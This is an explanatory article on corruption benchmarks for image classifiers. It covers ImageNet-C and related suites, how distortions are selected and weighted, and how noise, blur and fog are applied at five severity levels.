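# Common image corruptions as a test of how robust vision models are

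## What a corruption benchmark measures

A corruption benchmark measures how accurately an image classifier labels degraded pictures. The tester takes photographs that people have already labelled, applies noise, blur, fog or some other distortion to each one at several strengths, and counts how often the classifier gives the wrong label. These distortions, or corruptions, represent ordinary problems in taking or storing a picture, such as a badly focused lens, a dark room or a file compressed too hard. They are not tailored to the model under test. The best-known benchmark of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.

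An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which compute a probability for every label and return the most probable one. The labels and photographs usually come from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that made ImageNet the standard. The contest uses 1,000 categories and photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one correct label. Models are trained on about 1.2 million of these photographs and tested on a separate validation set of 50,000.

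Corruption benchmarks use top-1 error throughout. This is the share of test images on which the model's single most probable label is wrong. Older papers often give top-5 error instead, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the five most probable, because a photograph may contain several objects while its label names only one, as Dodge and Karam (2016) explain in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*. Readers can easily confuse the two measures in older results. The neural network AlexNet won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 16.4%, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), but Hendrycks and Dietterich give its top-1 error as 43.5%. For ResNet-50, a later and much stronger network, they give 23.9%. Both top-1 figures are clean errors, meaning errors on undistorted images.

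A model's error on clean images indicates how it will do on more pictures of the same sort. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) points out that people upload the best of several shots, so the training and test pictures are both mostly sharp and free of flaws. Pictures from a robot's camera are not selected this way. Distribution shift means that the data a model meets in use differ statistically from the data it learned from. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) divides it into covariate shift, where the images change, label shift, where some labels become more or less frequent, and concept shift, where the same image ought to receive a different label. Corruptions are a covariate shift, because a picture of a cat should still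 be labelled "cat" when fog is added. In the notation of *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y|X)$ remains the same, where $X$ is the image and $Y$ is its label.

### One photograph's path through the test

Dodge and Karam gave a photograph of a Persian cat to VGG-16, a well-known network at the time, which classified it correctly. They then tested distorted copies of the photograph. A little Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, changed the network's label to "toy poodle", and a little random noise changed it to "chow-chow". The label remained "Persian cat" when they applied JPEG compression or reduced the contrast.

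Scoring these copies takes no judgement because the tester only compares each answer with the original photograph's label, which here gives two errors in four. Since the original labels still apply, any labelled test set can be turned into a corruption benchmark with some computing. Each distorted copy also has a clean original to compare it with, so a change in the answer must come from the distortion. Wang and colleagues note that this one-to-one match is missing from most other tests of generalisation, which use new pictures in another style or from another angle and so change many things at once.

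ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, at five severity levels each, to the whole ImageNet validation set, producing 3.75 million distorted images. The model under test has normally been trained only on clean photographs.

A distorted photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat" even when the distortion is so strong that nobody could recognise the animal. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analysed how well people identified a different collection of distorted pictures, with 16 possible answers and 65 combinations of distortion and strength. People did significantly better than guessing in 54 of the combinations, but not in the other 11. A model's error on a picture from one of those 11 is weak evidence against the model, because the information needed for the right answer may be gone.

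### The two definitions

Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

(Their paper misplaces one bracket; the formula here follows Wang and colleagues.) Here $x$ is a photograph and $y$ its correct label, and $(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}$ means that the pair is drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution behind the ordinary training and test photographs. A corruption $c$ is a function that takes a picture and returns a distorted one. The classifier is $f$, and $f(c(x))=y$ means that it labels the distorted picture correctly. The probability $\mathbb{P}$ that this happens is the model's accuracy under the corruption $c$. The set of corruptions is $C$, and $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}$ averages the accuracy over that set.

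A model's corruption robustness is an average, so it depends on how much weight each corruption gets. Suppose a model correctly classifies 60% of foggy pictures and 40% of blurred ones. Its corruption robustness is 50% if the two corruptions are equally common, and 58% if fog is nine times as common as blur. In the 2019 paper, the weights are meant to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. ImageNet-C instead gives equal weight to each of its 15 corruption types, which two researchers chose, and a hospital or a car maker would want different weights. The benchmark's published score, the mean Corruption Error, rescales the results for difficulty before averaging them.

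Wang and colleagues' version also requires that the training data, $\mathcal{D}$, contain none of the corruptions in $C$. One can compute the formula without this condition, but the result then reflects, at least in part, how well the model has learned those particular distortions. The test is meant to measure how well the model handles distortions that were not in its training data.

The other common notion is adversarial robustness. An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to the image that makes a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the corresponding robustness as

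$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern of pixel-value changes added to the photograph, and $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size. The subscript $p$ determines how size is measured; a frequent choice, $p=\infty$, takes the largest change to any single pixel value. The size must be less than the budget $b$, a small number. The minimum is the model's lowest accuracy under any single pattern within the budget.

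As written, the minimum stands outside the probability, so one pattern has to do for all photographs together. The usual definition is harsher. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker choose afresh for every image. They work with the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse: for each image they take the highest loss that any allowed change can cause, and then they average these worst cases over all images. The matching quantity in terms of accuracy is

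$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_p<b\big).$$

An image counts as correct here only if the model labels it correctly under every allowed change. Accuracy measured this way can never be higher than accuracy against a single pattern laid over all the photographs. It may be far lower, because a model may withstand any such shared pattern and still fail on each photograph under a pattern made for it.

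Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy over distortions chosen in advance without reference to that model, while adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst distortion for that model within a set size limit. This limit usually keeps adversarial changes too small for a person to notice, whereas corruptions can be large and obvious.

Adversarial changes and common corruptions also differ in structure. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on corruption robustness, describes adversarial changes as typically meaningless pixel-level noise, while fog or blur lays a pattern over the whole picture. There is no reason to expect a model's score on one measure to predict its score on the other.

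### Why researchers built the test

By 2015 the winning network in the ImageNet contest had a lower top-5 error than a trained person, whose error is about 5%. A few studies from the following years made that achievement look narrower.

In 2016, Dodge and Karam tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with five kinds of distortion. Compression and low contrast did little harm until they became severe, but blur and noise did a great deal of harm. At a noise level where Dodge and Karam judged that people could still easily recognise the pictures, the networks' average accuracy fell below 20%. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that strong defocus blur cut the top-5 accuracy of VGG-16 from 90.88% to 60.97%.

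It was possible that such pictures are just hard, for anybody. To check, researchers put people and networks through the same test. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to tell ten breeds of dog apart. People and networks did about equally well on clean pictures, and people did far better on blurred and noisy ones. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, worked in a laboratory, with 16 everyday categories and pictures that flashed up for a fifth of a second. This is what a moderate dose of random noise did to accuracy in their experiment:

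| | No noise | Noise of width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.50% | 75.13% |
| VGG-16 | 89.91% | 44.02% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.70% | 34.02% |
| AlexNet | 70.00% | 19.29% |

All the networks except AlexNet started out ahead of the people, but every network fell far behind as the noise increased. Their answers became strange, with AlexNet and GoogLeNet labelling nearly every image a bottle. In the same study, people also kept a clear lead on eidolons, an artificial distortion that hardly anyone can have seen before. This is some evidence that people's advantage doesn't come only from a lifetime of practice with rain and bad light.

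The obvious remedy was to fine-tune the networks on distorted images, that is, to train the finished networks a little further on them. This worked well for the distortion used in fine-tuning. When Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on a mixture of sharp and defocused pictures, its accuracy under strong defocus blur rose from 60.97% to 87.01%, recovering most of the accuracy lost to blur.

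The benefit spread unevenly to other distortions. In the same experiments, training on the irregular blur from camera shake helped with defocus and straight-line motion blur, while training on defocus made results on motion blur slightly worse, from 83.32% to 80.66%. Hendrycks and Dietterich later summarised the paper as showing that training on one type of blur is not enough to generalise to others, which is a harsher conclusion than these figures support. In Dodge and Karam's *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a network tuned on either noise or blur did well on that distortion and failed on the other.

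The most striking evidence comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), though the 2019 benchmark paper credits it to the 2017 study, which tested only ready-made networks. In the 2018 work, networks trained from scratch on distorted pictures each beat people on the distortion they had trained on. Dodge and Karam had found their tuned networks still well below people, but they had only 250 training photographs and let their subjects look for as long as they liked, so the two results need not conflict. The 2018 networks' gains did not carry over to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either was close to chance on the other. Even networks that had mastered eight distortions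 together reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on a kind of noise left out of their training, where guessing gives about 6% and a network trained on that noise got above 70%.

If networks learn that way, a good score on one distortion is poor evidence of how a model will handle another, and developers who can choose which distortions to report can make almost any model look robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a fixed, varied set of distortions for testing, not training, partly to stop people from changing the test or reporting only selected results.

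The gap between people and networks in these studies reflects the networks of the time. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that the best models match or beat the best human observers on the new and deliberately odd distortions of LAION-C. But in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, and judged the models generally not robust. Models that are as accurate as people also still tend to fail on different images than people do. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, people agreed more closely with one another than with any model about which distorted images are hard.

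### What the test leaves out

Every image in ImageNet-C shows something from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the benchmark doesn't test how a model handles objects it has no label for. Other datasets, such as ImageNet-O, test this with images of unknown classes. ImageNet-C also doesn't test how a model performs when the correct label for an image has changed or when the training labels were wrong.

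The score also doesn't reflect confidence, because top-1 error counts low-confidence and high-confidence mistakes the same. Vasiljevic and colleagues noticed that VGG-16 was much less confident on blurred pictures, spreading its probability over many labels, and suggested that a system could use this to request another photograph. Nor does the score measure consistency from one video frame to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion benchmark for that, ImageNet-P, which tests whether a model keeps giving the same answer as a picture changes slightly.

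A corruption benchmark tests every model on the same fixed images. Someone who wants a particular model to fail can instead try one distortion after another and use the ones that work. The model's average score over distortions chosen in advance therefore puts no limit on how badly it will do against such an attacker.

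## Choosing the distortions

A model's corruption score depends on which distortions go into the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich picked 15 types for ImageNet-C, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. For nearly every type, they name a cause that the computed effect imitates. The table below lists these causes, along with four extra types the researchers supply for tuning. It also gives AlexNet's average error on each type over the five severity levels. The error figures come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), the first version of their paper. On clean photographs, AlexNet's error is 43.5%.

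| Group | Type | What it imitates | AlexNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | grain in poor light | 88.6% |
| | Shot noise | light arriving in separate particles | 89.4% |
| | Impulse noise | bit errors, which leave stray coloured dots | 92.3% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | a lens out of focus | 82.0% |
| | Frosted glass blur | a view through a frosted window | 82.6% |
| | Motion blur | a camera moving quickly | 78.6% |
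| | Zoom blur | a camera rushing towards the object | 79.8% |
| Weather | Snow | falling snow that blocks the view | 86.7% |
| | Frost | ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7% |
| | Fog | fog that shrouds the object | 81.9% |
| | Brightness | stronger or weaker daylight | 56.5% |
| Digital | Contrast | lighting conditions and the object's colour | 85.3% |
| | Elastic transformation | small regions stretched or squeezed | 64.6% |
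| | Pixelation | enlarging a low-resolution picture | 71.8% |
| | JPEG | lossy file compression | 60.7% |
| Extra | Speckle noise (noise) | noise that grows with a pixel's brightness | 84.5% |
| | Gaussian blur (blur) | smoothing over neighbouring pixels | 78.7% |
| | Spatter (weather) | rain or mud on the lens | 71.8% |
| | Saturate (digital) | colours made stronger or weaker in editing | 65.8% |

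The types differ a lot in difficulty. Impulse noise more than doubles AlexNet's error, while changing the brightness adds only 13 percentage points. Elastic transformation is the only type in the main list whose effect the 2019 paper describes without giving a cause.

The grouping is loose. Hendrycks and Dietterich list brightness under weather in their results, but Wang and colleagues list it under digital. This doesn't affect the average score when every corruption type has equal weight, but it would for anyone who averaged within each group first.

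Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruption types, one per group, for developers to tune on. Developers who adjusted a training method until it did well on the 15 test types would overestimate how robust the model is. Speckle noise, one of the four extras, is the least obvious choice for a collection of ordinary photographs. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, associate it with radar and medical imaging.

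Many researchers ignore the division between main and extra corruptions and test on both. *SwordBench* (2026) counts 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C, and *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports accuracy on 18, leaving out only Gaussian blur. This is harmless unless someone has tuned the model on the extras, in which case part of the score comes from distortions that helped shape it.

### From 31 candidates to 15

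Hendrycks and Dietterich give no procedure for choosing their distortions, but Mu and Gilmer (2019) describe how they chose theirs in *MNIST-C*. Their benchmark distorts MNIST, a collection of small black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits that researchers use for quick experiments.

They began with 31 distortions from earlier work on robustness and image processing. For each one, they looked for a strength that harmed a network's accuracy but left the digit readable. Then they trained networks on many combinations of the 31 to see which distortions caused similar failures, and kept 15 that covered different kinds of failure. Seven are adapted from ImageNet-C: shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, brightness, fog and spatter. Four move or reshape the digit (shear, scale, rotate and translate). The other four are a stripe of inverted pixels, a dotted line, a zigzag, and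 Canny edges, the output of a standard edge-finding program.

Mu and Gilmer had four criteria, and their results allow some check on each.

A distortion should be non-trivial, meaning that it should make models fail more often. A simple network that labelled 99.22% of clean digits correctly averaged 91.21% over the 15 types of distortion. It scored only 56.33% on shifted digits, but 98.26% under shot noise. Brightness also had little effect on this network, which scored 97.32%, but one of the adversarially trained networks in the same comparison scored 10.36%, about what guessing gives with ten digits. A distortion that is trivial for one model can therefore make another fail, so a designer who tests candidates on only one model may discard useful ones.

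A distortion should also preserve the image's label. Mu and Gilmer checked this themselves by looking through the images, without a panel of volunteers. This requirement limits a distortion's strength as well as its type, since a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

The third criterion is realism. Most of the 15 corruptions meet it easily because they are faults of the camera, the surroundings or the paper. Mu and Gilmer class Canny edges as a physical modification of the digit, along with spatter and drawn lines. That classification is hard to accept because no obvious accident turns a handwritten digit into a computed outline.

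The last is breadth, which Mu and Gilmer checked by training the simple network on all but one of the 31 candidates and testing it on the one left out. On average, this raised accuracy only from 90.4% to 91.7%, so most candidates are not substitutes for one another. There are exceptions, such as shifted digits. Accuracy on them rose from 56.33% to 87.39% without any in training, which suggests that some other candidate teaches nearly the same skill.

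### Near-duplicates

Critics of ImageNet-C have objected most to its narrow range of distortions. It contains three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but no rotation or shift, and nothing that hides part of the object. Laugros and colleagues made this criticism in 2019 and built a smaller set in response.

Their starting list had 17 distortions. They dropped two, JPEG compression and quantisation (rounding of pixel values), because a standard network kept more than 97% of its clean accuracy under them. This is the single-model test that the MNIST-C brightness result warns against, and AlexNet's error on ImageNet-C's JPEG pictures is 17 points above its clean error. Next they looked for overlaps. They trained one network on each kind of noise and tested it on the others, measuring accuracy as a fraction of the network's clean accuracy:

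| Trained on | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Speckle noise | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Training on any one of the three kinds of noise protected the network against all three, so Laugros and colleagues kept only Gaussian noise. Four kinds of blur behaved in much the same way, so they kept only defocus blur, which left ten distortions.

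Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, turned the idea into a number. Take two distortions $c_1$ and $c_2$, and train three identical networks: $m_1$ with $c_1$ added to its training pictures, $m_2$ with $c_2$ added, and a standard one with neither. Write $R_c^m$ for the accuracy of network $m$ under distortion $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

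$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction divides the gain on one distortion from training on the other by the gain from training on it directly. The score is 1 when the two distortions are identical and 0 when training on either doesn't improve robustness to the other. For Gaussian and speckle noise, the 2019 figures give $(0.98-0.87)/(0.99-0.87)\approx 0.92$ and $(0.97-0.81)/(0.98-0.81)\approx 0.94$, so the overlap is about 0.93.

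These overlaps seem to conflict with older findings that training on salt-and-pepper noise did not help with uniform noise, and that training on defocus blur did not help with motion blur. A difference in task difficulty may explain the conflict. In the 2019 study, the networks had to distinguish only five broad classes, such as birds and fish, and even the network not trained on noise kept about four fifths of its accuracy under noise. An overlap measured on an easy task with mild noise may not hold on a harder one, so a designer should measure it at the strengths the benchmark will use.

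For ImageNet-C, the 2021 study computed the score for every pair of the 15 types on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which required training about thirty networks and took two weeks on one graphics processor. The types that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped strongly. Laugros and colleagues then split the benchmark into the eight types with the most overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with four models that other researchers had trained to be more robust. On a scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better, the best of the four, DeepAugment, beat the ResNet-50 by 22 points on the eight overlapping types and by 10 on the rest. The other three models also improved more on the eight.

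Laugros and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's imbalance. They suggest that developers use ImageNet-C as their guide, so their models improve most on the corruptions weighted most heavily in it. That is plausible for the three models whose developers targeted common corruptions. But the fourth came from research on whether networks rely on texture or shape, and it shows the same uneven gain, 10 points against 5. Some of the difference may arise because it is easier to train models to handle damage to texture.

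They also found two distortions that have no overlap with ImageNet-C. One adds a border of a single shade around the picture, and the other covers a random square of it. Three of the four robust models did worse than the standard network on both. DeepAugment's score, where higher is worse, went from 53 to 60 on borders and from 63 to 72 on squares. A model can improve on all the noise, blur and weather in the benchmark while getting worse at recognising a partly hidden object.

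Critics of the 2019 benchmark paper propose adding a distortion to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none already there. This balances the suite in one sense, but the definition of corruption robustness weights distortions by how often they occur. If noise were three times as common as changes of brightness, three noise types would be about right, however much they overlapped. Neither the 2019 paper nor its critics counted how often each distortion occurs in real pictures.

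### How the suites compare

Later suites differ from ImageNet-C in size and purpose. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) introduced ImageNet-C-bar, made from corruption types that look as unlike ImageNet-C's as possible. ImageNet-3DCC uses the scene's three-dimensional layout, so its fog and blur depend on distance. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether models that handle both images and text can identify the distortion rather than the object.

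| Suite | Types | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 15, plus 4 extra | noise, blur, weather, digital |
| CIFAR-10-C | 15 or 19 | the ImageNet-C types, on small pictures in ten classes |
| MNIST-C | 15 | noise, blur, fog and brightness, shifts and rotations, drawn lines |
| Laugros and colleagues' 2019 set | 10 | one noise, one blur, interference, hidden areas, light and colour, changes of position |
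| ImageNet-C-bar | 10 | patterned noise, sparkles, checkerboards, rippling light |
| ImageNet-3DCC | 12 | camera noise, focus and motion blur, fog, flash, compression and data errors |
| *DistortBench* | 27 | blur, colour, compression, noise, brightness and contrast, spatial changes |

The original 15 corruption types are still used. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses them for ImageNet-C and two CIFAR sets, though only at the highest severity.

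Suites with the same number of corruptions can contain different ones. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models* (Altındiş, Dalva and colleagues, 2021) also describes 15 corruptions from the ImageNet-C collection, for testing models that outline each object in a picture, but it replaces frosted glass, zoom blur, elastic transformation and pixelation with the four extras. Small suites with speckle noise existed before ImageNet-C's final version. *Distortion Robust Image Classification using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) has five distortions: Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, speckle noise, Gaussian blur and motion blur.

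Researchers also remove corruptions from a test suite when they resemble the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) includes a model trained on Gaussian noise and omits that noise type from its overall result. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) trains a model on Gaussian and speckle noise, so a strict tester would count neither as unseen. Shot and impulse noise would also be doubtful because the noise types overlap.

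A report of an average over "eleven unseen distortions" means little unless it names them, because teams with different training data could reach the same number with different lists. Suppose a team trains its model on blurred pictures and on pictures with altered light and colour. To test on unseen distortions, it removes the five blurs, brightness, contrast and saturate from ImageNet-C's 19 types. This leaves eleven: four kinds of noise (including speckle noise), snow, frost, fog, spatter, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression. None of the suites in the table has exactly this list.

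Two published groups of eleven look similar but serve other purposes. The corruptions that Mu and Gilmer considered but did not select include eleven from ImageNet-C, among them speckle noise. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) offers 19 adversarial attacks, which are not common corruptions. It averages accuracy over eight of them and sets the other eleven aside, mainly for tuning.

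### Breadth, relevance and what counts as common

The strongest argument for testing many distortions is that some models improve on most of them and get worse on a few. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, adversarial training helped with noise and blur, but on the most severe contrast corruption the adversarially trained model was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the model trained on clean pictures. A suite of only noise and blur would have shown only the improvements. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* reports a similar pattern. One adversarially trained model, TRADES, scored between 73% and 83% on 16 of the 18 types, but 60.19% on fog and 43.11% on contrast. Someone choosing two or three convenient distortions would probably not pick those two.

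A broad set of corruptions will include some that are irrelevant to a particular use. Snow, frost and fog make up a fifth of the ImageNet-C types, but none of them will appear in pictures from a camera above an indoor production line. Parts lying upside down may well appear, which is why Laugros and colleagues included vertical flips in 2019. Real pictures can also have several faults at once, so Altındiş and colleagues ran a second test that combined one corruption from each group. They had to use the lowest severity because the combined pictures were no longer recognisable at the middle level.

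A researcher can also choose distortions for their effect on accuracy. *SwordBench*, a benchmark for methods that alter a model's internal representation of an image, keeps only Gaussian and shot noise for its detailed tests because only these two consistently lowered accuracy across networks. This selection suits an experiment that needs a reliable source of errors, but it would be an unfair measure of general robustness because it guarantees a poor result.

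Whoever compiles a list of common corruptions judges which ones are common. Hendrycks and Dietterich say their corruption types are frequent in natural images but give no counts. Laugros and colleagues drew on earlier papers and on industrial uses such as video surveillance, production lines and self-driving cars. In 2021 they wrote that the corruptions in benchmarks are "usually arbitrarily selected". Altındiş and colleagues doubt whether brightness, contrast and saturation are corruptions at all, since they vary naturally from one photograph to the next. This matters little for a robustness test, because these changes do not alter the correct label.

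Some later benchmarks, including ImageNet-C-bar and LAION-C, deliberately use unfamiliar distortions instead of common ones, so that a model is less likely to have been trained on anything similar. Their scores indicate how well a model handles new kinds of distortion, but are less useful for predicting how it will handle the faults of a particular camera.

A team that needs both kinds of information can run the standard 15 types, which allow comparison with published models, and then a second list based on faults found in its own pictures. It should report the two averages separately and finalise the second list before testing any model, so that it cannot drop the distortions on which the model it prefers does badly.

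## Applying each distortion at graded intensity

In ImageNet-C's code, each corruption function contains a list of five settings, and the severity level selects one. YAMLE, a machine learning library, includes a copy of these functions adapted to several image sizes. The settings below are YAMLE's values for ordinary 224×224-pixel ImageNet images.

### Speckle noise step by step

A digital colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (as much as possible). The speckle noise function does the following:

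1. Divide every number by 255, so that all values lie between 0 and 1.
2. For each value, draw a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. The severity level determines $c$.
3. Multiply the random number by the value itself.
4. Add the product to the value.
5. Clip the result, turning anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1.
6. Multiply by 255. The tester then saves the picture.

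In one line, with $x$ as the original value and $x'$ as the new one,

$$x'=\operatorname{clip}\big(x+x\,n,\;0,\;1\big),\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,c^2).$$

The five settings for $c$ are 0.15, 0.2, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.6.

The table shows how a bright grey pixel and a dark grey one change at the weakest and strongest levels when the random number is one standard deviation above or below zero. The bright pixel has the value 204, which is 0.8 after the division, and the dark one has the value 51, which is 0.2.

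| | Level 1 ($c=0.15$) | Level 5 ($c=0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Bright pixel (204): standard deviation of the noise | 31 | 122 |
| Bright pixel after a high draw | 235 | 255 (clipped from 326) |
| Bright pixel after a low draw | 173 | 82 |
| Dark pixel (51): standard deviation of the noise | 8 | 31 |
| Dark pixel after a high draw | 59 | 82 |
| Dark pixel after a low draw | 43 | 20 |

At the same level, the bright pixel gets four times as much noise as the dark one because it is four times as bright. The dark pixel gets only as much noise at level 5 as the bright pixel gets at level 1, and a completely black pixel never changes. A photograph taken at night therefore gets less absolute noise than one of a snowfield at the same severity level.

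Clipping also darkens the picture. At level 5, about a third of the draws would push the bright pixel above the maximum, and clipping sets all of these to 255. Low draws mostly keep their full effect, so the pixel's average falls from 204 to about 179. The speckles are coloured because each of the three colours gets its own random number.

### Gaussian, shot and impulse noise

Gaussian noise skips the multiplication in step 3, so dark and bright pixels get equally strong noise. Its standard deviations are 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38.

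Shot noise imitates a camera that counts particles of light. The function multiplies the pixel value $x$ by a number $k$, draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of random events) with that mean, and divides the result by $k$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{x/k}$, so a pixel four times as bright gets twice the noise. The noise increases as $k$ falls from 60 at level 1 to 25, 12, 5 and then 3 at level 5. At level 5 a white pixel corresponds to three particles on average, so only four values can occur in the picture: 0, 85, 170 and 255. The dark pixel from the table above turns black 55% of the time.

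Before clipping, the three kinds of noise have these standard deviations on the 0–255 scale:

| | Bright, level 1 | Dark, level 1 | Bright, level 5 | Dark, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 20 | 20 | 97 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 29 | 15 | 132 | 66 |
| Speckle noise | 31 | 8 | 122 | 31 |

At level 5 the three differ most in dark areas, where speckle noise is by far the mildest. This may partly explain why AlexNet makes fewer errors on speckle noise than on the other two.

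Impulse noise replaces a share of the pixel values with 0 or 255 and leaves the rest unchanged. The share is 3% at level 1 and rises to 6%, 9%, 17% and 27% at levels 2 through 5.

### A blur and a weather effect

Defocus blur imitates a badly focused lens, which spreads each point of light into a small disc. The function builds a grid of weights with equal values inside a circle and zeros outside, scales the weights so that they sum to 1, and softens the circle's edge slightly. It then replaces each pixel with the weighted average of the pixels under the disc, separately for each colour channel. The radius is 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels at levels 1 to 5. A disc of radius 3 averages about 29 pixels, and one of radius 10 about 317. The function uses no randomness, so the same photograph always gives the same blurred picture at a given level.

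The fog function draws a random cloud with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for generating artificial landscapes. It starts with a square grid that has values only at its corners. The centre of the square gets the average of the four corners plus a random amount. The middle of each side then gets the average of its four nearest known neighbours, which form a diamond around it, plus another random amount. This divides the grid into four smaller squares, and the function repeats both steps on each of them with smaller random amounts until every pixel has a value. Early rounds produce large banks of fog, and later rounds add fine wisps. The function then rescales the map so that its values $m$ run from 0 to 1.

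It combines the map with the photograph by

$$x'=(x+a\,m)\cdot\frac{M}{M+a},$$

where $M$ is the highest value in the photograph and $a$ is the thickness of the fog. The fraction keeps the result from becoming too bright, but it also shrinks the differences between pixels. Suppose that $M=1$ and that the bright and dark pixels both lie in fog of density $m=0.5$. At level 1, where $a=1.5$, their values change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.62 and 0.38. At level 5, where $a=3$, they become 0.575 and 0.425, a quarter of the original difference.

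A second setting controls how quickly the random amounts shrink from round to round. Levels 3 and 4 both have a thickness of 2.5 and differ only in this setting, which makes the cloud at level 4 more ragged.

Hendrycks and Dietterich generate a different fog pattern for each image because real fog varies even at a fixed intensity. They randomize the direction of motion blur for the same reason.

### What the five levels mean

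Hendrycks and Dietterich test each type of corruption at five levels because its effect can range from negligible to "pulverizing" depending on its strength. A test at only one level would be a poor measure of the type as a whole. They do not explain why they used five levels or how they chose the settings.

The settings follow no common rule. For Gaussian noise, each setting is about one and a half times the previous one. For speckle noise, the setting rises from 0.15 at level 1 to 0.2 at level 2, then jumps to 0.35 at level 3. The brightness function only brightens pictures and the contrast function only reduces contrast, although in the real world both brightness and contrast can increase or decrease.

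For two of the extra corruption types, the levels don't measure a single quantity. Spatter is water at levels 1 to 3 and mud at levels 4 and 5. Saturate removes 70% of the colour intensity at level 1 and 90% at level 2, but doubles the intensity at level 3, so level 3 isn't necessarily harder than level 2.

Levels of different types are not comparable either. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* gives the accuracy of Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, at every level of contrast and fog. The network had trained only on clean pictures and labelled 75.9% of clean test pictures correctly. Both corruptions shrink the differences between pixels, so the settings show how much of the original contrast each leaves (for fog, again assuming $M=1$):

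| Level | Contrast left by "contrast" | Accuracy | Contrast left by "fog" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 68.2% | 40% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 30% | 63.4% | 33% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 20% | 53.9% | 29% | 59.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 30.7% | 29% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 5% | 9.7% | 25% | 51.0% |

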